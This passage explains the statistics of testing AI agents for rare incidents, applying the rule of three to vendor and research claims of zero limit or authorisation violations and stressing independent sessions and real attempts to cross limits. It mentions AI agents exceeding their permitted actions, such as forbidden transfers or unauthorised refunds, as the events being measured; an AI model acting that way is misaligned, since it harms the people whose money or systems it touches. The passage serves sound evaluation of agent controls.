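An agent with incident rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of *n* clean runs. The 3-in-*n* rule of thumb comes from setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one incident occurs, it takes about 47,000 runs. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without an incident.

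The four-condition trial is therefore unlikely to measure the chance of a disaster, especially with a backstop in place. But it can measure how much the limits reduce productivity, and so how likely a disaster would have to be to justify them.

The same arithmetic applies to sellers' claims. Koby doesn't say how many tasks VeloXP's zero violations cover. The true rate could be as high as about 3% if they cover 100 tasks, or 0.03% if they cover 10,000. In Schmalbach's experiment, no agent went outside its limits in 64 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 4.7%. Microsoft reports that enforcing rules in code cut authorisation violations from 8% to 0% in its tests, while a defensive prompt cut them only to 6%. The fall to 0% is encouraging, but how sure we can be that the true rate is close to zero depends on the number of runs.

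Repeated tests of the same situation provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026), whose company sells payment controls for agents, reports no forbidden transfers in 69,297 tests. The tests came from only 790 independent sessions, so Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the rate of forbidden transfers at 0.38% per session.

A clean run is also weak evidence that an enforced limit works if the agent never tried to cross it. A thousand $20 refunds don't test whether the shop's software would stop one for $60. A buyer should ask how many independent runs the seller counted, and in how many the agent tried to do something the limit forbids.
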